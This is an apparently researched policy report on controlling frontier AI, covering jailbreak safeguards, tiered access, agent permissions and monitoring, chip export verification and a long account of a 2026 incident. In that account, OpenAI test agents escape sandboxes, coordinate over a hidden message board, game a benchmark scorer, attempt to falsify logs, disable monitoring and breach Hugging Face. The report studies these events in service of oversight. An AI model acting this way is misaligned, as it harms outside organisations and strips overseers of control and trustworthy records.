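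Most of the published evidence on these safeguards comes from OpenAI's own tests. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

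1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier may stop a request that the model accepts. But even when the refusal rate is high, someone who keeps trying may still succeed. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to watch accounts as well as single requests, because if someone fails nine times before succeeding, the account's history will show the failed attempts.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

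On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in those fields. At launch Anthropic offered it only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

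In October, Anthropic opened applications to more security professionals and created three tiers of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It kept the same division between the two versions when it released their successors in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

If Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it instead. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the classifiers block a request by mistake, the user may still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so Anthropic can be more cautious.

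Anthropic also gives business customers outside the verification programme narrower access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. These customers benefit from the model's skill but cannot use it for whatever task they like.

### Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones

A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and prove that someone could exploit it. The two requests can be identical, so a classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish them.

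Misuse is also rare, which causes the same trouble with false alarms that affects monitors of a model's reasoning. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. The alerts will include

0.99 × 100 = 99 harmful requests

and

0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Only about 1 per cent of the roughly 10,100 alerts are real. Reviewers spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to read them all. Better detection would hardly change this share, since catching every harmful request would add just one true alert. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, for half the alerts to be real.

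A slower, more thorough classifier could check the flagged requests before a person does. If it kept 95 per cent of the true alerts and dismissed 98 per cent of the false ones, about 94 true and 200 false alerts would remain. People could manage that number, but the second classifier may make the same mistakes as the first. Both could wrongly flag a professional security tester's request, for example.

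To do better, the developer needs information from outside the request, such as who sent it and what else that account has asked. Fable 5.2's safeguards check for patterns across several requests, which may also expose an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Users lose some privacy as a result. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although it is testing a system that runs the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

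Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5, an earlier version, was launched, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. If the rate was near 5 per cent, most of the people affected presumably had no harmful purpose.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. The number of blocks cannot confirm this, because a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests.

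### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no company yet had highly robust safeguards against misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. It released Fable 5 with new safeguards on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, Amazon researchers found a way around them, and the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of their report.

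An Anthropic source told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that officials called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. The White House sent a letter about the controls around 5.30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The order applied to foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A company can confirm that a real person owns an account without knowing that person's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

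Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours because it held the weights, but doing so probably did not make anyone much safer. The Decoder reports that many less capable models could spot the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Every model tested could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, but the government had treated it as a threat. A more accurate classifier would not settle that disagreement, because someone first has to decide what counts as harmful.

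Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### Keeping the weights secure

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers without any of the developer's controls. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

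Stealing a model's weights need not take long. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 800 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in under two hours. If the developer capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving security staff a better chance of noticing it. They can set and check such a limit without understanding the model.

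A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Shevlane recommended limiting the number of queries partly because of distillation. Anthropic says that it happens on an industrial scale and that the copies can lack Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also reports that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. To collect as much as before, a distiller would need roughly 10 to 100 times as many accounts or as much time, which a well-funded operation might manage.

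### Models that anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot check who uses the model, see their requests or withdraw the model. The developer can supply a filter with the model, but users can delete the filter, and they can often remove the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applied to cyber skills, people could download a model with abilities like Astra's by early 2027. The lag for a particular dangerous skill may differ from the lag in general capability. Either way, restricting a closed model mainly delays wider access to its abilities.

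Researchers are trying to make models that resist harmful modification. Shevlane describes an early method that made a network so sensitive that changing its weights ruined its performance, and others that encrypted the weights so that the network worked well only with a secret key. Newer methods include leaving dangerous material out of the training data and training a model so that later fine-tuning is less likely to restore a dangerous skill. None of these methods reliably stops a determined person who has the weights and enough computing power.

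Removing a skill without damaging useful ones may be especially hard in cybersecurity, because finding flaws in code takes much the same knowledge as writing good code. Some separation seems possible, since Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development and says this did not reduce the model's ability to carry out long coding tasks. But Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so nobody outside the company can try to restore those skills by retraining it.

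### Who gets access, and who decides

These controls give a few companies considerable power over other people's work. OpenAI and Anthropic now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. They also have a commercial interest in these decisions. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

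Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not distribute this kind of power, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. Wide availability may even favour people who are already powerful, since an employee cannot simply use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

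Outside rules could make companies more accountable, but they would also give governments more control. Shevlane hoped that structured access could keep AI away from governments that would use it for political repression. But a company may find it hard to refuse its own government, as Anthropic discovered in June.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security professionals were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

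OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should get AI cybersecurity capabilities before attackers can use them at scale. Anthropic takes a similar approach and announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it is offering $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Organisations in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), published by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst used an early Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

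But the participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. It expects verifying them to become a bottleneck. If open-weight models catch up before the flaws are fixed, attackers will be able to use those models to find many of them.

Academic researchers may have more trouble than security companies getting access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes structured access as a way for academics to study models they could not afford to build, but warns that it could entrench inequalities between institutions. It recommends standard procedures for granting access across AI systems. Shevlane would let researchers run analyses remotely, as Casper and colleagues propose for auditors. Shevlane also suggests that a shared hosting service could help laboratories that cannot afford to build their own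 controls.

Such arrangements would help researchers who study the models themselves, but people who want to use the models for other research face a different obstacle. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, so a biologist whose organisation has not qualified for Mythos has to use an older model for those tasks.

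## Limiting and recording what AI agents do

Checking who uses a model does little to control what the model does when it works on its own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal, and nobody reviews most of those steps beforehand. A company can limit what an agent can access, have a person approve certain steps, record what the agent does, and stop it. None of this requires knowing how the model reaches its decisions, but someone still has to foresee what the agent might try.

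### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

Security engineers try to give each program only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. An agent that arranges meetings needs to read calendars and send invitations, but not to open payroll records. If the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it, the damage should be limited to calendars and invitations.

For riskier work, a company can run the agent in a sandbox with few or no connections to other systems. Testers use sandboxes to measure a model's hacking skills, because they want to see its full ability without harming anyone.

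A system can also wait for a person's approval before a step that is hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting files. This works only if requests are rare. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and requests approval for 5 per cent of them, its user gets 100 requests a day, and many users will start approving them unread. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode to reduce this burden. A second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

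### Single actions and whole sequences

Suppose an office agent can buy supplies, but a manager has to approve any purchase over £100. If someone asks for a £450 desk, the agent could order the top, frame, drawers, shelf and fittings separately, at £90 each. Each order is within the agent's permissions, but the desk as a whole needed approval. Adding up the prices across the whole sequence would reveal the problem, even though each order passes its own check.

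The company could limit the agent's daily spending, but the agent could then order one part a day, or five agents could order one part each. Adding more rules will not cover every case, because a designer can review each permitted action but not every sequence of them. An agent with 50 permitted actions has 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible sequences of five steps.

A monitor therefore has to assess where a sequence of actions is leading. OpenAI built one after its long-running model evaded controls that checked each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. A monitor that follows only one session at a time would still miss a desk purchase split among five agents.

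### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran both without its product safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

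*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

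The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the same service. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the benchmarks.

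Many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

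The agents organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

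| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages in the package service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity, but it continued |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it had found |
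| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July.

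### Routes that designers did not list

Permissions depend on designers being able to list the routes by which an agent might act and close the dangerous ones. OpenAI had considered internet access, so its agents installed software from an internal service instead of public sites. But Wijk and colleagues found that the minimum permission the agents needed to install packages from this service also let them leave messages on the main board. OpenAI could not have closed this route by applying least privilege more strictly without changing the service itself.

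Closing each route after agents found it helped only briefly. The rebuilt package service came online early on 6 July, without the shared login that agents had previously misused. Less than two days later, agents had reached the internet through it again.

OpenAI would have found the agents' reasons even harder to predict. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate a passing answer to any of their tasks. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check. Much of what followed, including the attack, grew out of the agents' efforts to get past it by deception.

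OpenAI could still have tested its assumptions better. In a letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states objected that OpenAI had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

OpenAI now assumes that any single barrier may fail. It runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which separate a program from the physical computer underneath, and places two independent layers of network control around them. It also restricts its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. This is easier for designers because they only have to list what an agent needs, not everything it might try. But agents needed the package service too, so it would have been on such a list. OpenAI says it is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and using its own models to search for remaining gaps.

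### From an alert to a stop

Someone also has to be able and willing to stop an agent quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage systems and took control of an underlying machine. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

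Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor of the agents' reasoning and actions finds something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This is a sensible default because it lets staff stop a run before they understand what the agents are doing.

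It may still be too slow once an attack is under way, since the two steps can take an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's live credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after its internal data first leaked. Catching early signs would therefore matter more. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions it tested. But OpenAI ran both checks after it knew what had happened, so they show less about how its monitors would handle a new kind of attack.

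An incident on 20 September suggests that detection alone is not enough. California alleges in a lawsuit that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes. According to IBTimes UK, the state says the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. In August, OpenAI had said it was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

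The monitor and the controls for stopping a run must also be out of the agents' reach. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Knowing which agent acted

An agent identifier is a label or credential that shows which agent took an action and who is responsible for it. A website could use it to report a problem to the right company, and that company could cut off a single agent without stopping the others. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), consider identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs as ways to find out who uses agents, where, and for what purpose.

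Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the package service, so the login could not show which of them had done what. The agents chose their own names on the message board. Wijk and colleagues had to match the messages with records of individual sessions to find out which agents had written and read them.

Identifiers also fail if an agent can use someone else's. At Hugging Face, agents used real users' credentials, so a login record would have pointed to the wrong people. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations partly by comparing stolen credentials. A company could have its network attach an identifier to every outgoing request, so that agents could not remove it. But this would cover only traffic that passed through the part of the network that attaches identifiers, and the agents had sent theirs through a service that OpenAI never intended for that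 use.

### Recording everything and understanding it

An activity log records an agent's actions, when it took them and, in some systems, its written reasoning. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, although an internal research model like OpenAI's would probably not count as high-risk.

A complete record contains everything the agents did. Understanding it means being able to explain why they did it and say when they might do it again. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to a complete record but had much more trouble understanding the agents' behavior.

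Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. A broader search for any agent that had used the main message board brought the total to about 1,300. The first search had missed most of the agents because it covered only signs that investigators already knew to look for.

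To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and some agents had communicated elsewhere.

The agents also tried to falsify their records, because they thought the scorer would read them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent managed to make one command look like another. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out more successful tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors see. A log is much better evidence if the company stores it somewhere agents cannot write to.

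Even a perfect record would have been too long to read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At just one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They write that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well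 over a thousand pages of analysis.

The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but were not confident they would have. They still think they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Greenblatt later said that good methods for overseeing groups of agents are lacking, according to Mother Jones.

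People who studied the attack disagree about its purpose. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If so, moving the answers somewhere safer would do little to prevent another attack, though it might stop agents that are looking for answers.

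The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of these questions could take weeks or months. OpenAI examined the training and found that its models had sometimes been rewarded for probing systems outside their tasks. This probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. These rewards are a plausible cause of the behaviour, but knowing about them is not enough to predict which future tasks would lead to another attack.

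### Other incidents and California's lawsuit

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after an outside tester made a configuration error, according to SHOOTonline.

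OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that they include four Australian government bodies, and links the case to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for other incidents. OpenAI expects the review to take months.

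California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes and impose penalties. No court has ruled on these claims.

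The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents it was testing in more than 80 cases, though IBTimes UK notes that not all of these were successful attacks. The state also says OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public and gave investigators little beyond published information and redacted messages. If so, the state is hampered by secrecy, whereas Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read.

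OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that in September OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency even when an incident's importance is unclear.

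The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the attack. California calls it entirely foreseeable, while OpenAI's report attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, its responders had just found that agents had taken over the package service. That gave OpenAI good reason to expect the agents to try again, though it could hardly have predicted their exact route to Hugging Face.

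## Verifying chips and computations

Monitors and logs run on a company's own computers, so an outsider who reads them still has to trust that the company has declared all its computing. Regulators can partly check this by examining the chips. They can also ask a developer to prove certain claims about a model without handing over the model.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control AI chips more easily than data or algorithms. First, large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. By one estimate, there were only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.

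Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Finally, very few firms design or manufacture the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips for other firms, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of data centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip).

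A customs officer can count chips without knowing what a neural network is. The count shows how much computing someone could do, but little about what they are doing with it.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. A researcher explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, but Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant.

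### Locating a chip by the delay in its replies

Satellite navigation signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. A more promising method uses the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

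maximum distance = 300 km × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there would take almost 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than that, but a cautious verifier assumes the speed of light in case a smuggler has a faster link.

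A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might come from a distant chip or a congested network. The reply must be signed because otherwise any computer left behind in Malaysia could answer in the chip's place. Someone who extracted the chip's key could still cheat this way.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of the method on a rented cloud computer. The measured delays ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Signals take indirect routes and wait in queues, so the method overestimates distances and makes each circle on the map too large. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, because that location was wrong. The verifier therefore has to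 check the locations of the landmark servers as well as the chip's.

This precision is often enough to establish which country a chip is in, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). That precision is less useful near a border. To show that a chip 150 km from the Chinese border has not crossed it, a landmark next to the data centre would need to receive a reply within one millisecond. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, regard network measurements as a complement to other evidence because delays are hard to convert into distances.

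The method is cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used existing Google servers, so the lower estimate may be realistic. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

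### Inspections and other checks

A chip in a crate cannot reply to a landmark server, so location checks based on signal delay reveal little during shipping and storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares this method with others that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. In the paper, "novel" describes a method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls, although the necessary technology or legal framework exists.

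| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| Inspecting the site in person | Established | High | High |
| Directing a live video tour of the site | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
| Asking at short notice for randomly chosen chips back | Novel | High | Moderate |
| Measuring signal delay | Novel | High | Low |
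| Auditing how much computing cloud providers supply to each customer | Novel | Medium | Moderate |

If a customer has secretly passed on 5 per cent of its chips, a request for a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Even in-person inspections can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment works. Requesting a signed reply from each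 chip would also have exposed the replicas, because they had no working chips to produce one.

Because no single method is impossible to evade, they suggest using signal delay for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to ensure that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require chips to have location tracking or a remote off switch.

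The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic inspections count as one. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company might have time to move or replace equipment before inspectors arrive. The faked servers suggest this is a serious weakness.

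The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventories. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The bill was not yet law, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed that package every year for the last half century.

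In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

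Nvidia's later actions make his account more plausible. In December 2025 it announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps data centres monitor their chips. By early November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, so that government auditors could verify the identity and location of their chips.

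CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, so this equals a few large clusters. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish companies that ignore it.

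The software depends on the customer's cooperation, since the customer installs it on its own computers. Nvidia explains in detail how the service checks that a chip is genuine, but not how it would find a chip whose owner wants to hide it. The service can attest to the integrity of chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it only monitors the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

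Location checks also don't prevent the use of rented chips. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving them, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this as a growing practice. The Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking it with a rule in November. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who is using the chips and for what.

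### Recognising what a chip is doing

Cloud providers know how many hours of chip time each customer buys, because they charge for it. A customer who bought too little for a very large training run cannot have done one on that provider's chips. To learn more, a regulator needs to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Reading a chip's instructions would not help much, because they are extremely low-level, and it could expose private data.

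Power consumption can also help distinguish training from inference. In each training step, the chip runs the model, works out how to adjust the weights, and then updates them. During inference, it only runs the model. Updating the weights mostly means moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

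The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the drop in power raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

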